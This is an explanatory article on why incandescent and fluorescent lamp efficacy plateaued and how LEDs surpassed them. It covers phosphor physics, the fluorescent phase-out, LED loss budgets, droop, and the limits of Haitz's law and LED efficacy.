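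Weisbuch doubts that filtered incandescent lamps can perform well enough to compete with other light sources, and the efficiency figures support this doubt. The LED package of 2016 had a luminous efficiency of 20%, twice what a lamp could reach with a filter that is perfect except for a 5% leak. The filtered lamp's main advantage is its smooth spectrum, which shows colours very well.

### A narrow method and a broad one

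The limit on incandescent lighting depends on what counts as an incandescent lamp. In the table below, each row after the first defines the method or the job a little more broadly than the first row does, and the last column compares the limit with the 14.5 lm/W household bulb.

| What counts | Limit (lm/W) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tungsten in a household bulb that lasts 1,000 hours | about 15 | 1.0 |
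| Bare tungsten at its melting point | 52 | 3.6 |
| Tungsten at 2,800 K with a perfect filter that misses 5% of rays | 69 | 4.8 |
| Bare black body at the best temperature | 96 | 6.6 |
| Hot body at 2,800 K that emits only from 400 to 700 nm | 270 | 19 |
| White light by any means, colour rendering index of 80 | 414 | 29 |

The flattening of the efficacy record matches the first row. Household bulbs were slowly approaching 15 lm/W in 1935, and an engineer who concluded that they had little improvement left would have been right for the rest of the century. Glowing filaments in general had a higher limit. The infrared mirror had been patented 23 years earlier, and the limit for a filament with such a mirror is 18 times higher.

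But the broad limit would have been a poor guide to what people could buy. It follows from physics and ignores the sagging wire, the hot filter and the film of evaporated metal. More than a century after the patent, the MIT prototype had reached only a sixth of that limit. The narrow definition of the method, which includes the 1,000-hour life and the price of a replacement bulb, was the useful one for forecasting.

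## Why did fluorescent lamps flatten at about 100 lumens per watt?

A fluorescent lamp gets its light from a gas and a coating rather than a glowing wire, so tungsten's melting point and evaporation don't limit its efficacy. The tubes of the 1930s gave about 35 lm/W, by Weisbuch's figures, more than twice the efficacy of a household bulb. *Low Pressure Discharge Lamps* (Jüstel, 2024) links 100 lm/W to a phosphor blend from 1971. Forty years after that blend, the best tube on the market still gave only 116 lm/W, according to *Max Tech and Beyond* (Scholand, 2012).

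### One watt through the tube

The tube contains argon at a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure and a trace of mercury vapour. A voltage between the electrodes at its ends drives electrons through the gas, where they collide with atoms. Mercury takes much less energy to excite than argon, so the argon emits almost no light. An excited mercury atom soon falls back to its lowest state and emits an ultraviolet photon, usually at 254 nm and sometimes at 185 nm. A phosphor on the inside of the glass absorbs these photons and emits visible ones. The best coating is about four particles thick, according to Srivastava and Sommerer's *Fluorescent Lamp Phosphors*. A thinner coating lets ultraviolet through, and a thicker one blocks too much of the visible light.

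The gas turns roughly two-thirds of the electrical power into ultraviolet. Jüstel puts the share at 70%. Scholand puts it at 65%, with 26% lost as heat in collisions that excite nothing, 3% lost at the electrodes and 6% emitted directly as visible light. Srivastava and Sommerer give a higher figure, with two-thirds emitted at 254 nm and another 10 to 20% at 185 nm.

The phosphor emits about 0.9 photons for each one it absorbs (its quantum efficiency), and the standard red phosphor emits close to 1. But each visible photon carries much less energy than the ultraviolet photon it replaces. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so replacing a 254 nm photon with a 555 nm one leaves 254 ÷ 555, or 46%, of the energy. The other 54% heats the coating. This is the Stokes loss, and a better phosphor cannot reduce it if it still emits at most one photon for each one it absorbs.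 A blue photon at 450 nm has 56% of the ultraviolet photon's energy and a red one at 611 nm has 42%, so 46% is a fair average for white light.

Multiplying the three factors gives the share of the power that becomes visible light:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.46 = 0.29

Murphy's fluorescent spectrum had 349 lumens per watt of light, so a lamp that turns 29% of its electricity into light should give about 101 lm/W. Jüstel rounds the share to 30% and the result to 100 lm/W. With Scholand's figure of 65% for the gas's efficiency, the result is 94 lm/W. Good tubes fall in this range or slightly above it.

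The calculation also works for less efficient lamps. Jüstel estimates that compact lamps turn only about 40% of their power into ultraviolet, which leads to 58 lm/W. The compact lamp that Murphy measured was rated at 56 lm/W. *The electric lamp*, a 1979 review by Anderson and Saby, lists a 40 W tube that gave 80 lm/W and turned 23% of its power into visible light, or 348 lumens per watt of visible light. Scholand also gives 23% for a conventional tube, but his own figures add up to about 32%.

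A phosphor that turned every ultraviolet photon into a visible one would give 112 lm/W using Jüstel's 70%, or 118 to 130 lm/W using Srivastava and Sommerer's higher estimates, which include the 185 nm light. The lighting researchers whom Scholand interviewed expected the technology to stop at 125 to 130 lm/W. The method limit of the fluorescent tube was therefore about 130 lm/W, which left the best tube of 2012 a headroom of only a factor of 1.1. Even a gas that turned all its power into 254 nm light would raise the limit only to about 160 lm/W, because the Stokes loss would remain.

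### What each improvement added

The fluorescent lamps of 1938 used a zinc beryllium silicate phosphor and gave about 40 lm/W, by Jüstel's figures. In 1942 a group under A.H. McKeag at Osram-GEC in London introduced calcium halophosphate, a single compound that emits both blue and orange light. According to Lamptech (2011), it almost doubled efficacy, but by Jüstel's figures efficacy rose by half, to 60 lm/W. Manufacturers kept refining it, and a 40 W halophosphate tube eventually reached 76 lm/W.

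Halophosphate light contains little red, and its colour rendering index is only about 60. Adding a red phosphor could raise the index to 85, but it reduced efficacy to 50 lm/W. Around 1971, calculations showed that light in three narrow bands near 450, 550 and 610 nm could combine good colour with high efficacy. A phosphor blend tried in 1972 deteriorated too quickly in use. In 1974, J.M.P.J. Verstegen at Philips developed durable phosphors based on rare-earth elements, and lamps with a three-phosphor blend were on sale by the mid-1970s.

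Srivastava and Sommerer compare both kinds of phosphor in the same 40 W tube, which isolates the phosphor's effect. The halophosphate tube produced 3,050 lumens and the three-phosphor tube 3,400, a gain of 11%. The gain was 70% over the older tube with similarly good colour. The narrow-band phosphors therefore raised the efficacy of lamps with good colour far more than they raised the highest efficacy on sale. These rare-earth phosphors were also expensive and more than doubled the cost of some lamps. To save money, many makers applied a thin layer of them over halophosphate.

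Tubes also became thinner. The number in a tube's name is its diameter in eighths of an inch, so a T12 is 38 mm across, a T8 is 25 mm and a T5 is 16 mm. In the General Electric catalogue that Scholand used, ordinary four-foot lamps gave 84 lm/W for the T12, 92 for the T8 and 104 for the T5, all with a colour rendering index of 80 or more.

Tube diameter explains only part of the rise. In a wide tube, an excited mercury atom is more likely to lose its energy in a collision before its light gets out. In a narrow tube, more electrons and ions are lost at the wall. The best diameter lies between these extremes, and according to Scholand the T8 is closer to it than the T5. The T5 still did better because makers concentrated their development on it, to save glass and packaging and to suit smaller fittings. It also ran on high-frequency ballasts, and makers quoted its best results at 35 °C, near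 the temperature it was designed for.

A ballast limits the current. As the current in a gas rises, more atoms ionise and the resistance falls, so a tube connected straight to the mains would draw more and more current until a fuse blew. A plain resistor would prevent this, but Jüstel calculates that one in series with a 36 W tube on a 230 V supply would waste 56% of the total power, cutting efficacy from 100 lm/W to 44. Coils waste much less, and Anderson and Saby wrote in 1979 that makers could already keep ballast losses below 10% in most cases.

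Electronic ballasts lose less power themselves and also make the tube more efficient. They drive it at tens of thousands of cycles per second, which reduces the energy lost at the electrodes. Electrode losses took 20% of the power in the 1979 tube. Scholand counts operating frequency among the design changes that raised the efficacy of fluorescent lamps.

| Lamp | Lumens per watt | Colour rendering index | Source |
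|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial tubes, 1938 | about 40 | – | Jüstel |
| Early halophosphate, 1942 | 60 | – | Jüstel |
| Later halophosphate, 40 W T12 | 76 | about 60 | Srivastava and Sommerer |
| Three phosphors, 40 W T12 | 85 | about 80 | Srivastava and Sommerer |
| Three phosphors, 32 W T8 | 92 | 86 | Scholand |
| Three phosphors, 28 W T5 | 104 | 85 | Scholand |
| Best 25 W T5, 2012 | 114 to 116 | good | Scholand |

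Researchers also tried to get more ultraviolet out of the gas. A 254 nm photon rarely escapes at once, because other mercury atoms absorb and re-emit it many times on its way to the wall, and each time an atom absorbs it, a collision can turn its energy into heat. Changing the mix of mercury isotopes or applying a magnetic field spreads the atoms' absorption over slightly different wavelengths, so the photon escapes sooner. *Overview of Advances in Light Sources* (1986) reports that these methods raised ultraviolet output by 6.8% and 7%. Either would take a 100 lm/W tube to about 107 lm/W.

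### Two photons for one

The only way around the Stokes loss was quantum cutting, also called quantum splitting, in which a phosphor emits two visible photons for each ultraviolet photon it absorbs. Two 555 nm photons together carry 4.47 electronvolts, and a 254 nm photon carries 4.89, so mercury's main line has barely enough energy to produce them. Researchers worked with shorter wavelengths, whose photons carry more energy.

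*Optical properties of the quantum splitting phosphor YF3* traces the idea of getting two photons from one to Dexter, who argued in 1957 that it was feasible. It credits Piper's group with the first phosphor to exceed 100% quantum efficiency in visible light, in 1974. The phosphor was yttrium fluoride with a little praseodymium. A praseodymium ion that absorbs a 185 nm photon can fall back in two stages, emitting a photon at each. The measured quantum efficiency was about 140%, but fluorides react with mercury vapour, so the phosphor could not survive in an ordinary tube.

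General Electric looked for a durable oxide phosphor. It also tried to replace the mercury with xenon, in a project from 1993 to 1996 that the US government partly funded. The Advanced Technology Program's *Mercury-Free Lighting Could Provide Environmental and Economic Benefits* reports that the company patented an oxide two-photon phosphor, but that its xenon discharge reached only about two-thirds of the efficiency and output of a conventional lamp.

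General Electric's researchers had calculated a quantum efficiency of up to 125 to 135% for the oxide, strontium aluminate with praseodymium, under 185 nm light. But Srivastava and Setlur (2003) later reported in *Next Generation Energy Efficient Fluorescent Lighting Product* that it did not exceed 100%. The excited level of the praseodymium interacts with the energy band in which electrons move freely through the crystal, which lets energy escape as heat. Srivastava and Setlur could not demonstrate a tube that performed better than existing ones. Their result is hard to reconcile with the Advanced Technology Program's statement that oxide phosphors of this kind were already in use in conventional lamps.

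The highest yield came from Utrecht University, where Wegh, Donker and colleagues (1999) described a two-ion phosphor in *Visible Quantum Cutting in LiGdF4:Eu3+ Through Downconversion*. A gadolinium ion absorbs a far-ultraviolet photon, then passes part of the energy to one europium ion and the rest to a second. Each europium ion emits a red photon. Physics World's *Phosphors help switch on xenon* (1999) gives the quantum efficiency as 190%, and says the first transfer needs the high energy of xenon's 172 nm light and would not work with a mercury discharge.

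A lamp maker would still have needed green and blue phosphors as good as the red one. A second Utrecht material, which gave green and blue light, had a quantum efficiency of only about 120%. Xenon is also at a disadvantage because its 172 nm photons lose more energy than mercury's 254 nm photons when each is converted to a single visible photon. If xenon produced ultraviolet two-thirds as efficiently as mercury, and all three colours had a quantum efficiency of 190%, the lamp would give about 89 lm/W, less than a good ordinary tube. Its main attraction would have been the absence of mercury.

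Two-photon phosphors would have improved mercury lamps less, because they could use only the 185 nm light. If 10 to 20% of the power goes into that line, a second visible photon per ultraviolet photon would add 12 to 23 lm/W. This would have been a useful gain on 100 lm/W, but no phosphor combined the necessary yield with a long life in mercury vapour. The industry researchers Scholand interviewed thought such a phosphor was unlikely to reach the market, and one listed its colour, stability and lifetime as unsolved problems.

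### The yellow lamp that gave 180 lumens per watt

The low-pressure sodium lamp, a much more efficient discharge lamp that Philips introduced in Europe, had been on sale since the 1930s. Its excited sodium atoms emit yellow light at 589 nm, close to the peak of the eye's sensitivity. The lamp needs no phosphor, so it has no Stokes loss. According to Anderson and Saby, a 180 W version gave 183 lm/W by 1979, compared with 80 lm/W for the fluorescent tube in the same table. Jüstel puts the best efficacy of low-pressure sodium lamps at about 200 lm/W.

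The two lamps in the 1979 table differ in both parts of luminous efficacy. The sodium lamp turned 36% of its power into visible light, against 23% for the fluorescent tube, and each watt of that light gave about 510 lumens, against 348. The sodium lamp's largest remaining loss was heat, with half its power escaping by conduction to the wall. The sodium must stay above 200 °C to keep enough vapour in the tube. Most of the lamp's improvement over the years came from better insulation, including a coating on the outer glass that reflects infrared back inside.

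The lamp renders colour poorly because practically all its light has one wavelength. Under it, a red car and a blue one differ only in how dark they look. Jüstel gives its colour rendering index as −50, on a scale that can go below zero. Road authorities could accept this, but few people would have wanted such a lamp at home.

Between these extremes, other discharge lamps sacrificed less colour quality for a smaller gain in efficacy. High-pressure sodium lamps have a broader, whiter spectrum, and a 400 W model gave 120 lm/W in 1979. *Overview of Advances in Light Sources* describes an electrodeless laboratory lamp from the 1980s, filled with metal halides, that exceeded 170 lm/W with a colour rendering index of 52. Even leaving LEDs aside, the 100 lm/W limit therefore applied to mercury ultraviolet with a one-photon phosphor, not to electric lighting in general. That combination was the most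 efficient then in wide use for indoor white light.

### The mercury ban

Fluorescent lamps are now leaving the market by law. The Minamata Convention, an international treaty on mercury pollution, covers them because every tube contains a few milligrams of the metal. Delegates from 147 countries agreed in 2023 to end fluorescent lighting by 2027, according to CLASP's *Global Leaders Agree to Full Phase-Out of Fluorescent Lighting*. The current schedule stands in the Minamata Convention on Mercury's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025), which bars manufacture, import and export for general lighting after these dates:

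- end of 2025: compact lamps of up to 30 W with a built-in ballast
- end of 2026: other compact lamps, and halophosphate tubes
- end of 2027: three-phosphor tubes

Where national law allows, people may keep using the lamps they have and shops may sell their stocks. The International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) reports that China, the dominant producer of fluorescent lamps, has approved measures in line with the treaty. The Sun's *Japan approves ban on fluorescent lamp production and trade by 2027* reports that Japan's cabinet has approved its own staged ban, with stages running to the end of 2027.

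LEDs are generally more efficient than the fluorescent lamps they replace. The IEA puts compact fluorescent lamps at around 50 lm/W, the average LED now on sale at close to 100 lm/W and the best at 230 lm/W. CLASP, which campaigned for the ban on fluorescents, says LEDs are on average 40% more efficient. The gap was similar between the 2016 LED and fluorescent tubes that Pattison and colleagues compared.

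The treaty restricts mercury and sets no standard for lumens per watt, and it came too late to have caused the plateau. Competition from LEDs is a more plausible rival explanation, at least for the last few years. By 2012 manufacturers were already moving research money from fluorescent lamps to LEDs and other types, and Scholand doubted they would finish the improvements then in development, which would have added 10 to 14%.

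## How did LEDs pass the older lamps?

An LED makes light in a crystal, without a hot filament or mercury vapour, so it avoids the limits that held back lamps based on them. It took decades to make use of this advantage. The first LEDs on sale gave about a millionth as much light as a household bulb, and for most of their history LEDs were practical only for jobs that needed very little light.

### Light from a junction

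Electrons in a semiconductor crystal can have energies in two ranges, the valence band and the higher conduction band. They cannot have energies between the two, and this energy gap is called the band gap. When an electron leaves the valence band, it creates a vacancy called a hole, which moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Manufacturers dope the crystal with traces of other elements so that one side, the n-side, has spare conduction electrons and the other, the p-side, has spare holes. The two sides meet at a junction.

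A voltage that makes the n-side negative drives electrons and holes towards each other, as Physics Today (2001) explains. When an electron drops into a hole, it can release its energy as a photon. That energy is close to the band gap, so the gap sets the colour:

wavelength in nanometres = 1,240 / energy in electronvolts

A band gap of 2.76 electronvolts gives blue light at 450 nm, and a gap of 2.0 electronvolts gives red light at 620 nm. Makers adjust the gap by changing the crystal's composition. For example, adding more indium to gallium nitride shifts the light from blue towards green.

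A metal filament cannot work this way because, as Weisbuch explains, its electrons have a continuous range of energies with no gap to fall across. They lose the energy they gain from the current to vibrations of the crystal, and the metal glows only because it gets hot. A blue LED emits light in a band about 20 nm wide from a chip far too cool to glow from heat, so it is not limited to the 52 lm/W of melting tungsten or the 96 lm/W of the best black body.

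LEDs also don't need the fluorescent lamp's ultraviolet step, because a designer can choose a band gap that gives visible light directly. White LEDs usually still need a phosphor, but it converts blue light. Turning a 450 nm photon into a 555 nm one keeps 81% of the energy, compared with 46% when starting from mercury's ultraviolet.

An LED's wall-plug efficiency can exceed 100%. In the 1950s Kurt Lehovec saw photons of 2 electronvolts from a crystal in which the power supply gave each electron only 1.8. The crystal's heat made up the difference. *On The Search for Efficient Solid State Light Emitters* (Weisbuch, 2019) describes a later infrared LED that emitted more power than it drew, but its output was too low to be useful. The losses in a real LED therefore come from its materials and construction.

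### From Round's crystal to white light

In 1907 Round, a radio researcher at the Marconi company, was studying crystals that might convert alternating current into direct current. He noticed that silicon carbide glowed when a current passed through it, described the glow in a 21-line note, and returned to radio. The note was forgotten until 1969. In the Soviet Union, Oleg Losev discovered the glow independently in the early 1920s and studied it for years. By 1928 he had worked out that the energy of each photon roughly matched the energy the voltage gave an electron, before physicists had developed the band theory that explains why. Losev had no students to continue the work, and he died of hunger during the siege of Leningrad in 1942.

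In 1951 Lehovec explained why silicon carbide glows, using the new theory of junctions from the semiconductor research that also produced the transistor. He later found that the material emitted about two photons for every million pairs of electrons and holes. Nick Holonyak of General Electric demonstrated a practical red LED in 1962. Other colours followed, but Weisbuch gives efficacies of only 0.4 to 4.5 lm/W for the next generation of red, yellow and green LEDs, and 0.01 lm/W for blue ones made of silicon carbide.

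One difficulty was getting the light out of the semiconductor. In a direct-gap material, an electron can fall straight into a hole and emit a photon. In an indirect-gap material, a vibration of the crystal must take up the difference in momentum, so emission is much rarer. But direct-gap materials also absorb their own light strongly. In early red LEDs made of gallium arsenide phosphide, a direct-gap material, only about 3% of the photons escaped, compared with about 30% in indirect-gap gallium phosphide, so for years gallium phosphide made the better lamp.

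Laser researchers developed a structure that made LEDs more efficient. They put a thin light-emitting layer between layers with a larger band gap. These outer layers confine the electrons and holes but let the light through. The structure allowed lasers to run continuously at room temperature from about 1969, and LED makers adopted it in the following decade. By 1990 red LEDs had reached 10 lm/W.

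White light also required an efficient blue LED, but gallium nitride, the best candidate material, looked hopeless. No affordable crystal had the right atomic spacing to grow it on, and nobody could make it p-type, which some theorists thought was impossible. In the early 1970s the large industrial laboratories gave up most of their work on visible LEDs to develop infrared lasers for telecommunications.

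Isamu Akasaki began working on gallium nitride in 1974. By 1986 his group could grow good crystals on sapphire by first laying down a thin, highly defective film of aluminium nitride. At the end of the 1980s he, Hiroshi Amano and their colleagues noticed that doped samples gave more light under an electron microscope. Shuji Nakamura, at the Japanese company Nichia, later explained that hydrogen had attached to the doping atoms and disabled them, and that the electron beam had broken the bond. He showed that heating the crystal had the same effect.

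The National Academies' *Assessment of Advanced Solid-State Lighting* (2013) dates bright blue LEDs to 1993 and credits them with making efficient white lighting possible. Optics & Photonics News describes how a yellow phosphor on the blue chip produced a slightly bluish white. White LEDs went on sale in 1996, according to Electronics For You's *How White LEDs Improved and Changed*. Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2014.

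Even the successful crystals had 100 million to a billion dislocations per square centimetre, enough faults to ruin most other semiconductors. Weisbuch says that researchers still don't fully understand why nitride LEDs tolerate them. The most likely reason is that the uneven distribution of indium stops electrons and holes from travelling far enough to reach the faults.

### Buyers who needed very little light

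The first commercial LEDs appeared in 1968, as indicator lamps from Monsanto and a numerical display from Hewlett-Packard. Each LED gave about 0.001 lumens, compared with about 900 from a 60 W bulb (Haitz, Kish and colleagues, 2000, *The Case for a National Research Program on Semiconductor Lighting*). That was enough for indicator lamps, which only have to be visible, and LEDs soon replaced small incandescent bulbs in that use.

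Makers of indicator lamps had little reason to raise efficacy. Each function needed one lamp however good it was, and the instrument around it used 10 to 100 W, so a more efficient lamp would have saved little power by comparison. This changed around 1985, when cars began to need a high-mounted brake light. The first LED versions used 75 indicator lamps, so brighter LEDs meant buying fewer of them. Haitz and colleagues call this the first market in which buyers would pay extra for efficiency.

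Traffic signals suited LEDs even better. A conventional red signal used a 140 W bulb that produced nearly 2,000 lumens, but its red filter let through only 200. By 2001 a set of 18 red LEDs could match that filtered output with 14 W, including losses in the power supply. The tenfold saving in power came largely from not needing a filter. At about the same time, white LEDs gave only 20 lm/W, a little more than a household bulb and a quarter as much as a fluorescent tube.

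Early white LEDs were also very expensive. The National Research Council's *Partnership for Solid-State Lighting* (2002) reports that a workshop speaker put the price of small white LEDs at 50 cents to $1 per lumen. At the time, a dollar could buy four 100 W bulbs that together gave 6,000 lumens. Sales of LEDs for phone screens, television backlights and car lamps supported the industry in the meantime, and general lighting became the largest LED market only from about 2012.

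Even leading advocates of LEDs expected efficacy to level off early. Haitz and colleagues, who worked at Hewlett-Packard and Sandia National Laboratories, wanted the US government to back a research programme of about $500 million. Without a breakthrough, they forecast, white LEDs would reach 40 lm/W in 2005 and plateau at 40 to 60 lm/W by 2010. The 2005 forecast was close, since Pattison and colleagues put warm-white packages at about 40 lm/W around 2006. But efficacy did not plateau, and warm-white packages reached 137 lm/W by 2016.

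Haitz and colleagues had assumed that the best laboratory results of 1999 would become ordinary production. They knew that this forecast covered only known designs and did not establish a limit. At 50 lm/W a lamp would turn only 12% of its power into light, and they saw no law of physics against 200 lm/W, though they called their proposed route to it a "leap of faith". The US later ran a national programme, so their forecast for a world without one was never cleanly tested.

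### Where the watt went in 2016

The 2016 package turned 1 W of electricity into 0.66 W of blue light and then 0.416 W of white light. Pattison and colleagues give the total loss at each stage, and approximate values for the losses from droop and from light trapped in the chip and package. The remaining entries in this table can be calculated by assuming that the blue, green and red light centre on 450, 540 and 620 nm.

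| Loss | Milliwatts (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Electrical resistance | 33 |
| Electrons and holes that recombine without emitting light | 124 |
| Droop at the operating current | 84 |
| Blue light trapped in the chip | 99 |
| Stokes loss in the phosphors | 148 |
| Photons that the phosphors absorb and don't re-emit | 34 |
| White light trapped in the package | 62 |
| White light that leaves the package | 416 |

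The chip lost little energy to resistance, since it needed only 2.85 volts to produce photons of about 2.76 electronvolts. The loss in the second row occurs when electrons and holes meet at faults in the crystal and their energy becomes heat.

Gallium nitride bends light so strongly that much of it gets trapped. A ray that meets the surface at too shallow an angle reflects back inside, and by Weisbuch's figure only about 12% of the light can leave through a single flat face. Makers solve most of this problem by roughening the surface or growing the crystal on patterned sapphire, so that a reflected ray meets the surface at a different angle the next time and may escape. In the 2016 chip, about 87% of the blue light got out.

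The package's 137 lumens also fell short of what an ideal spectrum would give, mainly because the red phosphor emitted over a broad band. Part of that band lay in the deep red, where the eye responds weakly.

A complete lamp is less efficient than the LED packages inside it. The package figures assume a chip at 25 °C, and Pattison and colleagues estimate that the heat inside a light fitting cut the chip's output to 88% of that level. The power supply passed on 88% of the electricity and the optics 90% of the light, so a fitting built from these packages gave about 95 lm/W, less than the 108 lm/W of a good fluorescent tube with its ballast. The LED tubes that reached 149 lm/W the same year gave cooler white light, which is easier to make efficiently, and many products also gain efficiency by running their chips at a lower current.

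Combining red, green and blue LEDs would avoid the phosphor losses, but green and amber LEDs are much less efficient than blue ones. In 2016 a colour-mixed package gave only about 90 lm/W.

### Droop

Droop is the fall in an LED's efficiency as the current through each square centimetre of chip rises. Pattison and colleagues estimate that raising the current from 10 to 35 amperes per square centimetre reduces the light per unit of current by about 10%, and that raising it further to 100 reduces it by about another 15%.

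The usual model has three ways for electrons and holes to recombine. If each cubic centimetre contains n electrons and as many holes, they recombine at faults at a rate An, emit photons at a rate Bn², and lose energy by a third process at a rate Cn³. The share that emits light is

efficiency = Bn² / (An + Bn² + Cn³)

At low current, most of the loss occurs at crystal defects, and efficiency rises with n because Bn² grows faster than An. At high current, Cn³ grows faster than both, so efficiency falls. Efficiency peaks at n = √(A/C), where it equals B / (B + 2√(AC)). Better crystals raise this peak by reducing A, but they don't reduce C.

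For years engineers disagreed about what the third process was. Many thought electrons were overshooting the light-emitting layer. In 2007 a group led by Shen attributed droop to Auger recombination, in which an electron and a hole recombine and pass their energy to another electron instead of emitting a photon. The first theoretical estimates put this effect far too low to explain droop. The formula could not settle the question because very different values of A, B and C fit the same measurements.

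Weisbuch and his colleagues looked for the energetic electrons directly. They treated the surface of a working LED with caesium so that electrons could escape into a vacuum, measured their energies, and found a group with the energy expected from Auger recombination. Another team shone blue light on a crystal containing green-emitting and ultraviolet-emitting layers. The ultraviolet layers lit up, although a blue photon carries too little energy to excite them, so some electrons must have gained energy inside the crystal. Weisbuch is a party to the dispute, but the second experiment supports his side without relying on his measurements.

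A manufacturer can avoid much of the droop by spreading the current over more chips, but this costs more. The current density of 35 amperes per square centimetre in Pattison and colleagues' analysis is a compromise between low cost and high efficiency, much as the 1,000-hour life was for the incandescent bulb.

### Six improvements multiplied

Weinold, Kolesnikov and Anadon traced the best warm-white LEDs back to 2002 in their 2021 conference paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Performance Improvements and Cost Reductions*. They collected data from patents, scientific articles, company datasheets and industry roadmaps, and interviewed experts. They calculated the efficiencies that nobody had published. For droop, for example, they measured how far each brightness curve in the datasheets fell below a straight line at 350 milliamperes. The shortfall was 32% for a 2002 product and 11% for one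 from 2015.

Overall efficiency rose from 5.8% in 2002 to 38.7% in 2020, on a scale where 100% is a lossless lamp with an ideal white spectrum. If the ideal is 414 lm/W, efficacy rose from about 24 to 160 lm/W. The 2025 *Nature Energy* paper has almost the same result, 5.8% in 2003 and 38.8% in 2020, according to Inside Lighting's *Six Core Insights from the LED Revolution* (2025).

Overall efficiency is the product of the efficiencies of the separate steps. The conference paper gives figures for five of these steps, and the phosphor row below is calculated from the totals. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each step's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

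| Step | 2002 | 2020 | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage (photon energy ÷ energy supplied) | 70% | 99.5% | 1.42 | 19% |
| Recombination that emits light, at low current | 55% | 90% | 1.64 | 26% |
| Light kept despite droop | 65% | 90% | 1.38 | 17% |
| Light extraction | 60% | 90% | 1.50 | 21% |
| Phosphor conversion (implied) | 52% | 64% | 1.23 | 11% |
| Match to the ideal white spectrum | 74% | 83% | 1.12 | 6% |
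| All steps | 5.8% | 38.7% | 6.7 | 100% |

No single step improved by more than a factor of 1.64, but together the steps raised efficiency 6.7-fold. Engineers could work on several separate losses in an LED at the same time, whereas with a filament they could essentially only work on its temperature. By 2020 most of the steps were within about ten percentage points of their physical limits.

Costs fell even faster. Weinold and colleagues modelled every manufacturing step for a low-power package in a hypothetical American factory, and found that its cost fell by 95.5%, from $1.11 in 2002 to about 11 cents in 2012 and about 5 cents in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The biggest cause was larger wafers, the discs on which makers grow the crystals. A 50 mm wafer yielded 851 chips and a 200 mm wafer 26,838. The number of chips grew more than the 16-fold increase in area because makers also wasted less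 of the wafer at the edges and in the cuts between chips. Wafer processing, once two-thirds of the total cost, became so cheap per chip that by 2020 packaging accounted for 60%. Most real factories are in Asia, so the model is a better guide to the causes of the fall than to actual prices.

### Research, manufacturing and borrowed knowledge

Press accounts of the 2025 paper differ on what drove this progress. Inside Lighting opens by saying that the biggest leaps came from manufacturing lines, not laboratories, while Electronics For You reports that research and development produced most of the efficiency gains. Much of the conflict disappears when cost and efficiency are considered separately, since both accounts attribute the fall in cost mainly to scale and better manufacturing.

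According to the conference paper, targeted research brought most of the efficiency gain where engineers understood a loss and could simulate a better design, as with light extraction, voltage and spectrum. They did not understand droop or recombination at faults, and most of the gain there came from factories that varied the growing conditions over large numbers of wafers and kept what worked. Droop, for example, fell by two-thirds while physicists still disagreed about its cause.

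In the table, the steps that the conference paper credits mainly to research account for 46% of the gain, and those it credits mainly to manufacturing account for 43%. But according to Inside Lighting, the 2025 paper credits research with most of the improvement in recombination. Counting that step as research would raise the share of research to 72%. The claim that research drove efficiency therefore depends heavily on how one classifies a step to which both laboratories and factories contributed.

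Some of the knowledge behind LEDs came from outside lighting. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Targeted funding of innovation for the energy transition* gives two examples. Indium tin oxide, which conducts electricity but lets light through, had long served to heat aircraft cockpit windows before LED makers used it to spread current across their chips. Early white LEDs gave only a cold light until a chance conversation between two professors at a conference led to phosphors that could make it warm.

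According to Inside Lighting, the 2025 paper attributes at least 8.5% of the efficiency gain between 2003 and 2020, and nearly all the improvement in colour rendering and colour temperature, to such spillovers from other technologies. The 8.5% doesn't include spillovers from before 2003, such as the theory of junctions from electronics and layered crystals from laser research, without which there would have been no efficient blue LED to improve. The cerium in the common yellow phosphor had also been used in lighting before, as the part of Welsbach's gas mantle that glowed.

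### Haitz's law

The best-known measure of LED progress comes from Hewlett-Packard's sales records for red LEDs. Haitz and colleagues found that in each decade since 1968, the light from each package had risen about 30-fold and the price of a lumen had fallen 10-fold. People soon called this Haitz's law, by analogy with Moore's law for computer chips. In a tribute to Haitz published by Sandia National Laboratories (2021), his co-author Jeff Tsao recalls that LEDs were still feeble in 1999 and says the law continued to hold for the next ten years.

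The figure of 30 may be slightly too high. A rise from 0.001 lumens in 1968 to 10 in 1998 is 10,000-fold in three decades, or about 22-fold per decade. A Physics Today article that Haitz co-wrote gives a factor of 20 and attributes part of the increase to putting more LEDs in each package.

Weinold and colleagues reject light per package as a measure of technical progress. Several small chips can produce as much light as one bright one, and published charts have sometimes mixed single-chip and multi-chip packages without distinguishing them. When the team plotted them separately, single chips had improved much less than packages with many chips. Very bright packages may be undesirable anyway, since they cause glare and their high current increases droop. Compound Semiconductor's *The flaws in Haitz's law* also calls total brightness per package an outdated measure.

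Light per package also has no ceiling. A white LED that gave 20 lm/W in 2000 could not have become 30 times more efficient by 2010, because 600 lm/W is well above the limit for white light of good colour. The package could still give 30 times more light if it used more power. A chart of Haitz's law can therefore keep rising after efficacy has stopped improving, so it may not show the plateau.

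## Are LEDs now flattening too?

The efficacy of the best phosphor-based white LEDs has begun to level off. The most efficient packages on sale give about 240 lm/W, close to the practical ceiling for their type, while the average LED sold gives less than half that. White sources that mix coloured LEDs without a phosphor have a higher ceiling but still perform worse, because green and amber LEDs are inefficient.

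### Where 255 and 330 come from

The ceiling of 255 lm/W comes from Pattison and colleagues' 2018 paper, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020) also uses it. It applies to a warm-white phosphor-converted package at 3,000 K with a colour rendering index of 80, running at 25 °C with 35 amperes per square centimetre of chip. Pattison and colleagues assume that the blue chip will turn at most 90% of its electricity into light, and that at most 95% of the light will remain after mixing and scattering in the package. The phosphors add a Stokes loss, which better materials cannot remove.

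The 2016 package gives an idea of how large the Stokes loss is. By power, its white light was about 8% blue, 21% green and 71% red. Making that mixture from 450 nm light leaves about 76% of the energy, so the ceiling works out at

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.76 × 414 = 269 lm/W

If the Stokes loss were the only loss, the ceiling would be roughly 315 lumens per watt. Other losses, including another 5% of the photons wasted in the phosphors, bring it down to about 255.

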